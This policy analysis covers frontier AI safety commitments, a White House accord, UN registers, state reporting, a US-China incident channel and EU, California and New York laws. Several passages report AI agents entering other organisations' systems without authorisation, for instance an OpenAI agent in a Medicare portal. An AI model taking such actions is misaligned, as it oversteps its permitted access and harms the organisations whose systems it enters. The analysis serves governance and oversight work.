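There is much less evidence on adherence than on publication, and most of it concerns what outsiders can see, such as whether a safety report came out with a model. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in xAI's February draft of the framework. The final version came out a month after the model, without those thresholds.

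Google had a similar dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It opened the model to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" release and published a model card some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google answered that it was keeping them. Whether it kept them depends largely on whether an experimental release counts as "deployment", a term the Seoul text does not define.

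The break-ins of 2026 are harder to classify. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, by the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. None of these is plainly a breach, because the companies promised at Seoul to assess and reduce risks, not to prevent every incident. How the companies acted beforehand matters more. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on internal emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents hacked the platform Hugging Face. If that is accurate, it bears directly on commitment I, to assess risks, and commitment VI, to assign enough people and resources to the work.

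An independent auditor could look into such questions, but few frameworks provide for one. G42 committed to annual external audits. Anthropic committed to outside reviews roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Without audits, as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's practices are better or worse than its documents suggest.

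### The White House accord

The newest pledge by American companies is mostly about auditing and oversight. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of six companies: Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Five American companies that signed at Seoul did not sign this pledge: Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic and Microsoft.

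Mascellino describes four layers of checks in the two-page text:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into other systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
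3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism and adds no regulatory requirements, though the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Deutscher (2026) observed in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already followed several of the practices. In a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a route to self-regulation but pointed to unanswered questions. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

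In substance, the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in some ways and stronger in others. Its four layers include no thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model. But it adds an external auditor, while commitment VIII at Seoul does not oblige a company to involve outsiders. The board committee would also be new for some signatories, at least on paper. In SaferAI's study, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all scored 10% or less on having one.

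The text set no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published deadlines also do not require a company to release its auditor's findings.

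In this case, the recognition came from a national government instead of the UN. A president endorsed company pledges without obliging anyone to enforce them. About nine weeks later, a meeting with a body responsible for following up led the companies to go from stating principles to setting dates. A UN resolution would need an equivalent body, and most resolutions don't have one.

### What a UN text could do

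The lightest option is a paragraph in a General Assembly resolution. The choice of verb would matter, because "welcomes" and "endorses" express approval, whereas the Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note of" and "notes" are neutral. A resolution could note the Seoul commitments, call on signatories without a framework to publish one by a set date, invite other frontier developers to do the same, and ask the Secretary-General to report a year later on which of them had. The report would be the most valuable part, because UN staff would have to compile a list of the companies that had published frameworks.

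A public register would make the list permanent. The Assembly could ask the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, or another part of the secretariat, to keep a page on which any frontier developer may appear if it meets certain conditions. The conditions would have to be ones that a small office could check without testing a model:

- The company has published its current framework and every earlier version, with reasons for each change.
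- The framework contains thresholds, and says when the company would halt development or deployment.
- The company has published a safety report for each frontier model by the day it released the model.
- An external auditor has reviewed the company's compliance within the past year, and a summary is public.

Only nine of the twenty signatories met even the second condition at the end of 2025, according to METR's comparison. The third would have excluded xAI after the release of Grok 4, at least until it published the missing report. DeepSeek could apply even though it signed nothing at Seoul.

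Removing a company is harder than admitting one. An office can strike off a company for missing a filing date, because a missed date is easy to establish. Removing a company for releasing a model above its own threshold would take a panel with technical expertise, access to the company's test results and a willingness to offend a powerful government. If the thresholds stayed as vague as they are now, the panel would rarely have a clear case.

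The third possibility is a common baseline, a single reference text that the UN would assemble from existing ones. Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister of science and technology, were the co-leads on safe, secure and trustworthy AI at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other groups in Geneva in July 2026. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they called on the UN to develop a "common reference baseline for safety", grounded in human rights law. They named the Seoul commitments as one of its sources, along with the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two sets of technical standards. Countries could then see the existing minimum and build their own rules on top of it.

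UNESCO's recommendation is addressed mainly to states, the G7 code to organisations that develop advanced AI, and the OECD principles to both. A baseline drawn from these texts would need separate chapters for governments and companies, as the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights have. The drafters would also have to decide what to do when one text is stricter than the others. If they kept only what all the texts share, they would probably lose the thresholds and the promise to hold back a model, which are the most distinctive parts of the Seoul commitments. If they took the strictest provision on each point, the result would be something like SaferAI's 54% composite and would be harder to negotiate.

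Finlay and Bogantes Zamora seem to want the stricter kind. They argue that companies should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, which no signatory promised at Seoul. Governments have not adopted this proposal, which comes from two people who led one part of the meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 country delegations attended. It lists global divides in AI, capacity building, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation among the recurring themes, but not a safety baseline. The next session, in New York in May 2027, is the obvious place to press for one.

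### How earlier pledges fared with the UN's name on them

The UN has lent its name to voluntary standards for companies before. The largest example is the Global Compact, which Secretary-General Kofi Annan launched in 2000. A company joins when its chief executive commits to what are now ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and it must report its progress every year. The Compact's office removes companies that stop reporting, and has removed thousands.

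That rule has made companies file reports, but the office does not generally verify what is in them. In 2010 the UN's own Joint Inspection Unit criticised the Compact for lacking adequate entry criteria and effective monitoring, and warned of a risk to the UN's reputation. A 2015 study by Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash, covering almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010, found that members improved more than non-members on superficial measures but did worse on the costly and fundamental ones. The study cannot entirely rule out that companies with problems were keener to join, but it is hard to read as evidence that membership makes a company behave better. The Compact's reporting rule also looks worryingly similar to what an AI register would be able to enforce.

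The **climate portal** comes closer to a register of individual promises. Peru and the UN climate secretariat opened it in 2014, as NAZCA, for pledges by companies, investors, cities and regions. A year later, in the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement, governments welcomed such efforts and encouraged everyone making them to register there. This combined a resolution with a register, almost exactly as someone might propose for AI.

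The UN's portal for climate pledges now lists tens of thousands of organisations, but it was hard to tell which of them had kept their pledges because the baselines, dates and scopes differed. In 2022 an expert group appointed by the Secretary-General recommended stricter criteria for net-zero pledges, annual public reporting and, eventually, regulation. That year a related UN-backed campaign, Race to Zero, tightened its conditions on fossil fuels. Some large banks threatened to leave the financial alliance tied to the campaign, and the alliance dropped its requirement that members meet the campaign's criteria. Frontier developers could make the same threat, and each departure would do more damage because there are so few of them.

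General Assembly support had a firmer result in the **Kimberley Process**, which aims to stop the trade in diamonds that finance rebel wars. The Assembly unanimously backed the idea of a certification scheme in December 2000, while diamond-producing states, importing states, the industry and campaigners were still negotiating it. The scheme began in 2003. Participating states pass laws to control their trade in rough diamonds, certify every shipment, and trade rough diamonds only with one another. In 2004 the scheme suspended the Republic of the Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for.

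The Assembly's endorsement gave the scheme standing, but the pressure came from national laws and the threat of losing access to the market. The scheme's definition of conflict diamonds has also proved too narrow. It covers diamonds that rebel movements sell to fund wars against legitimate governments, so it did not cover the Zimbabwean army's killing of large numbers of miners in the Marange diamond fields in 2008. The participants decide by consensus, and they have repeatedly failed to agree on a wider definition. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped create the scheme, left it in 2011.

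The Montreux Document of 2008 deals best with the problem of whom to address. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the work after a series of abuses by private security firms in Iraq. The document addresses only states, restating their existing legal duties and listing good practices, with separate parts for the states that hire the firms, the states where the firms operate and the firms' home states. It is not binding, and the UN played only a small role, circulating it as a document of the General Assembly and the Security Council at Switzerland's request. The United States and China were among the seventeen states that first supported it.

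A separate code of conduct for the firms themselves followed in 2010. About 700 companies had signed it by 2013, when governments, firms and civil society groups set up an association in Geneva to certify and monitor its members and hear complaints. Only around 135 joined at the start. Joining meant fees and inspections, while signing the code had cost almost nothing. The association gained influence when customers began to insist on membership. The US State Department made it a condition of some of its large security contracts, and the UN adopted a similar rule for the armed guards it hires.

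In the two cases where a standard had some influence over companies, someone could deny them something valuable, either access to the diamond trade or a security contract. The Global Compact and the climate portal could only remove a company's listing. For AI, the closest equivalent that the UN itself controls is its purchasing. It could decide to buy AI services only from developers on the register. Its budget is tiny next to the developers' revenues, so this would matter mainly if national governments copied the rule.

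### Is recognition worth having?

The main argument for UN recognition is speed. A treaty can take a decade to negotiate and bring into force, while the General Assembly could adopt a resolution within months, and no parliament would have to ratify it. A UN text would also give investors, public buyers and courts a standard to cite. A developer that published neither a framework nor safety reports would then find it harder to call itself careful.

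Recognition could also bring the growing number of pledges under a single baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI have now signed four: the Seoul commitments, the White House accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles. These overlap but don't match, and a company accused of breaking one can point to another. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris Call lacks effective enforcement, and no one has described the other three very differently. A single baseline would at least let outsiders compare companies on the same terms.

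However, a company with a poor framework could use UN recognition to appear more legitimate, as critics accuse some members of the Global Compact of doing. Cohere's framework scored 8% and contains no capability thresholds, yet a resolution welcoming the commitments and all their signatories would recognise Cohere as fully as Anthropic. The Assembly could largely avoid this by naming no companies, using a neutral verb, and giving public credit only through a register with real conditions for entry. Companies would then gain less from recognition, and some might not apply to the register. An empty register would be embarrassing, but more accurate than one that admitted every company.

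Recognition might also freeze weak promises in place, as the Kimberley Process froze its definition. The UN could limit this risk by recognizing a dated minimum that companies may exceed and reviewing it every two years. Referring to each company's framework "as updated" would be worse than freezing the promises, because the UN would be endorsing in advance any change the company made. The Assembly is in a better position to revise such a text than the participants in the Kimberley Process are, since it can decide by majority vote if consensus fails.

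A more political worry is that governments would treat recognition as a substitute for law. Duball describes the White House accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes, and a UN welcome could give other governments a similar excuse not to legislate. There is some precedent for a non-binding text leading to law instead. France in 2017 and the European Union in 2024 adopted laws that turned parts of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights into duties for large companies. But those laws came six and thirteen years after the Principles, which is a very long time in frontier AI.

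The hardest objection to answer is that companies can stay away. A register open to every developer would at least let DeepSeek apply, and DeepSeek's new policy suggests that a company may write a framework without having signed a pledge. But a developer that wants no outside scrutiny can choose not to apply. Private security shows how much that can matter. Russia never supported the Montreux Document, and Wagner, the Russian mercenary company that became the most notorious firm in the industry, never joined the association in Geneva, so neither the document nor the association gave anyone leverage over Wagner.

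## What could states report about the developers under their jurisdiction?

States could report their frontier AI laws and who enforces them, the developers they host, and serious AI incidents. The first two would be fairly easy to report, since almost all of the information is already public or should be. Incident reports would be more useful, but governments would be much less willing to file them. The record on chemical and biological weapons suggests that states report fairly reliably when they have a legal duty to do so and a properly staffed agency reads the reports and can send inspectors. Where reporting is only a political promise, close to half of states don't file at all.

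Reporting also partly solves the problem of companies that don't apply to join a UN register. If DeepSeek declined to apply, China could still list it in a national report without the company's agreement.

### Who tells whom

A company would first report to its government, which would then report to an international body. A UN text would deal only with the second step. The pledge "Companies will publish a safety framework" would become something like "each state will list the frontier developers it hosts and say where to find their frameworks". All 193 UN members could comply, including the 187 that host no company that signed the Seoul commitments, most of which could answer "none". A government that dislikes safety frameworks could also comply, by reporting that it does not require them.

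The General Assembly could invite states to report, or a treaty could require them to. States already report on their weapons-related laws under Security Council resolution 1540.

A government can report only what it knows about developers, which depends largely on whether its law lets it demand information from them. A few national laws already require companies to report incidents, but most countries have no such requirement.

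### What goes in, and who sees it

The three kinds of content need different treatment. One possible design is this:

| Content | When a state reports | Who receives it | What is public | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and supervisory body | Once, then yearly updates | UN secretariat | Everything | Anyone who can read the law |
| Developers, with links to their frameworks | Yearly | UN secretariat | Everything | Other states, researchers, journalists |
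| Serious incidents | Within days, plus a yearly summary | Affected states first, then the secretariat | The yearly summary | The affected states |

Because the Seoul definition of frontier AI is relative, a civil servant in a country with one middling AI company can't easily tell whether that company belongs on the list of developers. A fixed threshold for training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) is easier to apply, but it goes out of date and misses models that are dangerous for their size. The secretariat could publish a new threshold each January, and states could also list any company that has signed the Seoul commitments. It would also have to be clear which state reports on a company that works in several; the examples below assume it is the state where the company has its headquarters.

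Incident reports have to be triggered by an event. The closest precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states negotiated within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. When a release of radioactive material could cross a border and affect another country's safety, a state must notify the countries that may be physically affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. An AI version could cover unauthorised access to computer systems abroad, the theft of a frontier model's weights, and deaths or serious injuries in another country.

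States could publish laws and lists on a public web page, but they should not post unfixed security holes there. Incident reports should go first to an office in the affected country that is staffed day and night. Even an up-to-date list of contact points would be useful, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare intrusion showed.

### What a government could ask its companies for

The companies have already promised to share some information with their home governments that they do not publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, combines this with their promise to assess risks before and during training, and lists eight things a company could disclose before starting a frontier training run.

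The first two columns below follow Belfield. The third is a suggestion for how much of each item a state could pass on in a national report.

| Item | Why a company might object | What the state could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Rivals could guess release dates and change their plans | Nothing before release |
| Expected compute | It gives away costs and likely performance | Whether the run exceeds the reporting threshold |
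| Training data, including any biological sequences | Good data is a competitive advantage, and disclosure could help copyright claimants | Nothing |
| Expected capabilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold | Rivals could learn how good the model will be | A warning to other governments if the danger is serious |
| How the company will monitor the model during training | Details could expose weaknesses to hackers | A link to the published framework |
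| Location, owner, power source and size of the computing cluster | It gives away costs and could help an attacker | The country |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Details would help an attacker | Whether the government has reviewed it |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Very little, since companies usually publish this afterwards | All of it |

Belfield argues that the burden on companies would be small, because they need this information to plan a training run anyway. That seems right for dates and compute, but less clearly so for expected capabilities, which developers have often predicted badly. Even a rough prediction would give a government time to prepare, though.

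A government can also check several of the items against each other. Suppose a company reports that it will train on 100,000 chips for 90 days, and that each chip will average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run should use roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company declared only 5 × 10²⁵, the government could ask what the chips will be doing for the other five-sixths of the time. The explanation may be innocent, such as a second project on the same chips. But to hide a large run, a company would have to falsify several figures consistently, and the size of the cluster is hard to conceal from satellites or the local electricity company.

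Belfield's list of eight items stops at the training run, so none of them would necessarily have revealed what OpenAI's agent did in the Medicare portal. Governments would need incident reports to learn about events like that.

### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

Like a UN text on AI, the **Chemical Weapons Convention** (in force since 1997) binds states but has to cover private companies, which own most of the plants that handle the relevant chemicals. Each member therefore sets up a national authority, a government office that collects data from companies and declares it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members must also pass laws that make companies cooperate.

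Manufacturers use thiodiglycol, for example, in inks and dyes, but it is also one chemical step away from mustard gas. If a plant makes, processes or uses more than one tonne of it in a year, the company tells the national authority, which declares the plant to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. Above ten tonnes, the plant is open to routine inspection. The inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice, can stay for up to four days, and compare the company's records and equipment with what the state declared. They may also take samples. For less worrying chemicals, the thresholds are higher and the visits shorter.

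The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and the only UN members outside it are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. About 80 members have declared a total of roughly 5,000 industrial sites that inspectors can visit. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once every twenty years, though they visit the riskier ones much more often.

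Even this system depends heavily on states' honesty and efficiency. The United States filed its first industry declaration in 2000, almost three years late, because Congress and the executive branch were slow to pass the necessary laws and regulations. Syria declared its chemical weapons programme when it joined in 2013, but left out so much that the OPCW spent more than a decade trying to establish what was missing. Exporting and importing states both declare their trade in certain chemicals, but their figures often don't match.

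The **Biological Weapons Convention** is much weaker. It entered into force in 1975 with no inspectors and no duty to make declarations. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, and later expanded the forms. By 15 April each year, a state should report on its high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. A small support unit in Geneva distributes the reports but does not check whether they are true. Each state decides whether to make its reports public, and many choose not to.

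For more than thirty years, fewer than half of the members reported in any given year. In 2023 a little over 100 of the 185 members did. Readers can't tell whether a missing report means that a country has no laboratories to declare, that its officials had no time to fill in the forms, or that its government has something to hide. The members have tried to make reporting easier with a form on which a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare", but many states do not send even that.

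States may also submit false reports. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from its first year, 1987, while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly through ostensibly civilian institutes. Russia acknowledged an offensive programme in its 1992 report, after defectors described it to Western intelligence services.

The two regimes differ in so many ways that nobody can be certain which difference explains the gap in reporting. The chemical convention makes declarations compulsory, has an agency of several hundred people to follow up on them, and restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The easiest lesson to apply to the AI report is to require a reply from every state, including those with nothing to declare, and to make someone responsible for requesting missing replies.

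Checking what states report would be harder for AI than for chemicals. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how one government could verify another's account. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips almost immediately if states let them in. To check what the chips had been doing, they might rerun part of a declared computing job in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such data centre exists yet. Most of the methods in the paper still needed years of research. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which can test many kinds of claim and have plenty of precedent.

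None of this is necessary for the first two parts of a national report. Anyone can check whether a link leads to a framework.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States has proposed to China a two-country version of the third part, incident reporting. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue, held under their existing arrangement for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first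 dialogue on AI* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi approved the idea during Xi's state visit that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' summaries. Both list, almost word for word, a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the Americans wrote "SI incidents", for super intelligence, and the Chinese wrote "AI incidents". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

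Neither government defined an incident; *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted the omission in the American text. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent later described the channel as a way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. But by 17 November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

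Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better model. It gave the two governments a list of reasons to use their existing hotline, and the AI channel has no such list. Each government agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Each also agreed to warn the other if its early-warning systems picked up unidentified objects, where that could create a risk of nuclear war.

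The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks, but China's account of the meeting contains no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is a significant political statement, but it does not create a reporting arrangement. As of early December, neither government appears to have published a definition of an incident or announced that it had used the channel.

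Even a well-designed bilateral channel would leave most countries out. If one had existed in June, the United States could have used it to warn China about the OpenAI agent, but the server was in Australia. Aggregate health statistics might not have met a national-security test either. Asked whether dialogue with Washington was enough for global governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should be the "main channel" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). But Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

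### Two sample reports

A national report could fit on one page. This one comes from Halvia, an invented state with two frontier developers.

| Heading | Halvia's report for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Law | AI Safety Act 2026. Developers must publish a safety framework, and must tell the supervisor about serious incidents within 72 hours. |
| Supervisor | Halvian AI Office, 40 staff. It can demand documents and impose fines, but cannot stop a release. A duty officer answers the incident line at all hours. |
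| First developer | Lantern Labs. Framework version 3, with links to this and all earlier versions. It contains thresholds and conditions for halting development. An outside firm audited the company in May (summary linked). |
| Second developer | Quern Systems. No published framework. The Office fined the company in October, and Quern has promised a framework by April 2028. |
| Serious incidents | One. On 9 June a Lantern agent under test entered a hospital supplier's server in Aldora. Lantern told the Office on 11 June, and the Office told Aldora on 12 June. |
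| Withheld | Technical details of the incident, which the Office has given to Aldora. |

The entry about Quern is the most useful. It names a company that has not done what Halvian law requires, and because it comes from Quern's own government, Quern cannot easily dismiss it as a campaign group's opinion. The description of the supervisor is also informative, because it shows that the office can fine a developer but cannot stop a release. That is much less power than readers might expect from the title "AI Safety Act."

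Aldora, another invented state, has no frontier developer and sends a nil return:

> **Aldora, 2027.** We know of no company or public body based in Aldora that trained a model above the reporting threshold. We asked our two largest data-centre operators and the four AI companies with the highest revenue. We have no law on safety frameworks. No Aldoran developer has reported a serious incident to us. Our contact point is the duty desk of the National Cyber Centre. *Optional: incidents from abroad.* We have one to report. On 12 June, Halvia told us that a Halvian agent had entered a hospital supplier's server.

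Because the nil return states whom Aldora asked, a reader can judge how hard the government looked and can object if it overlooked somebody. The contact details are useful even if the country has little or no AI, because Aldora may need to receive a warning at short notice.

The optional line gives a second government's account of the same event. If Halvia had left the intrusion out of its report, anyone comparing the two pages would notice. The comparison would miss incidents that neither government knew about or that both preferred to keep quiet. But it requires no inspectors, and it lets states without developers report more than "none".

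### Where reporting could go wrong

**Trade secrets** should not be much of an obstacle to a page like Halvia's, which contains almost nothing that a company could reasonably call confidential. They matter more when the company reports to its government. The chemical convention has rules on handling confidential business information, and the state and the OPCW can agree beforehand which parts of a plant inspectors will see. The main American chemical industry association supported ratification on those terms. By contrast, in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared they would expose companies' secrets. A UN text on AI would be easier to negotiate if it left the sensitive items in Belfield's list with national governments.

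A state might also **protect its national champions** by leaving a company off the list or describing a serious incident as minor. Omitting a well-known company wouldn't work, because outsiders could name it within a day. Playing down incidents would be much easier, and host states also have a legal incentive not to ask about them. The report could counter this a little by including whether developers must report incidents and how many reports the supervisor received. American developers disclosed break-ins in 2026, so an American report for that year that listed no incidents would not be believable.

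Some governments would be honest but **know very little**. The US government may well have been in that position over the Medicare intrusion, and an obligation to report to the UN would not by itself have changed that. An official might have had to write down that no law required OpenAI to tell anyone, which would be useful for legislators to know. A government also needs people who can understand what a developer sends it. Forty staff might be enough to collect frameworks and chase late incident reports, but probably not to tell whether a company's estimate of its model's abilities is reliable.

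The most serious worry is that governments would report instead of acting. The biological weapons reports began as a modest first step, and nearly forty years later the member states still have no system for verifying them. A government could point to its AI report whenever anyone asked what it was doing about AI, even if most of the answers in it were "no".

The drafters could make this harder by asking each state what it has done about each problem it reported the year before. They could also set a date, perhaps after the second round of reports, for the General Assembly to consider whether to ask for more. Neither measure would oblige Halvia to do anything further about Quern. If Quern missed its April deadline and the Office did not pursue the matter, Halvia would have to admit this in its next report, but it would still have met its reporting duty in full.

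## Which governments already require safety frameworks by law?

The European Union and California have turned the central Seoul promise into law, and New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea requires the developers of very large models to manage severe risks, but not to publish how they do it. China's binding rules mostly cover the content AI services produce. The United States, home to eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories, has no federal law on safety frameworks. Hardly any of these laws require a company to stop developing a model it considers too dangerous.

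| | European Union | California | New York | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | As in California | Developers of systems at 10²⁶ operations or more that meet further criteria | Generative AI services open to the public |
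| Main document | Safety and security framework, if the company follows the code | Published framework | Published framework | Results of risk management, sent to the ministry | Security assessment and algorithm filing for influential services |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline for severe-risk incidents |
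| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| Supervisor | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services for reports, attorney general for penalties | An office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general for penalties | Ministry of Science and ICT | Cyberspace Administration of China |
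| Late 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts in January 2027 | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines | In force since August 2023 |

### California and New York: follow what you wrote

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, builds on documents that companies were already publishing. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to spot dangerous capabilities, the measures it takes against them, how it protects model weights and how it decides whether to release a model. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

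California's law lets each company decide how much risk is too much, then makes that decision enforceable. If a company writes that outside experts will test its safeguards before every release and then skips the test, the attorney general can take it to court. Under the Seoul commitments, the company would only have broken a promise. The company can still skip the test lawfully if it first removes the commitment and publishes its reasons. xAI could therefore have dropped its commitment to outside testing under this law, but it would have had to explain why.

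With this technique, legislators don't need to know where a threshold should be. But it makes every precise promise a legal risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, and the frameworks were already vague.

The revenue test also leaves a gap. A start-up with little revenue can use investors' money to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without having to write a safety framework. It must still report incidents and publish basic information about its models.

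New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has the most detailed account of how it changed. An early version would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in the state and required outside evaluations. Legislators removed both provisions, along with whistleblower protections, and adopted California's criteria for which developers are covered. They kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's.

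CSIS estimated that California's law would reach only xAI and OpenAI, because public data from the research group Epoch AI showed just three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026. That is almost certainly too low. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and the law applies to what they actually used. Anthropic, for one, has published a framework specifically to comply with it. (CSIS also has the law starting in January 2027, a year late.)

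How narrowly a law defines an incident may matter more than which companies it covers. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agent got into the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. But the law counts loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and nothing public suggests that this happened. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the intrusion to California, let alone to Australia.

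### The European Union: a legal duty and a recognised code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but it does not mention safety frameworks in these duties. The duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it is based.

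The detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties, while one that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
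2. It identifies the systemic risks of each model. It always has to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people.
3. It defines levels of risk and says which of them it would accept.
4. It tests the model, applies safeguards and compares the result with those levels.
5. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable.
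6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model before releasing it.

The fifth step comes closer than anything else in these regimes to the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model. The company still sets the level, but the AI Office can question whether it is reasonable. In California, the attorney general can ask only whether the company followed its framework and told the truth about it.

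The public sees less under the European code than in California, which requires a published framework in every case. Signatories of the code publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. According to CSIS, the code also lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the company cannot find suitable experts. Even with these exceptions, industry objected that the requirement went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

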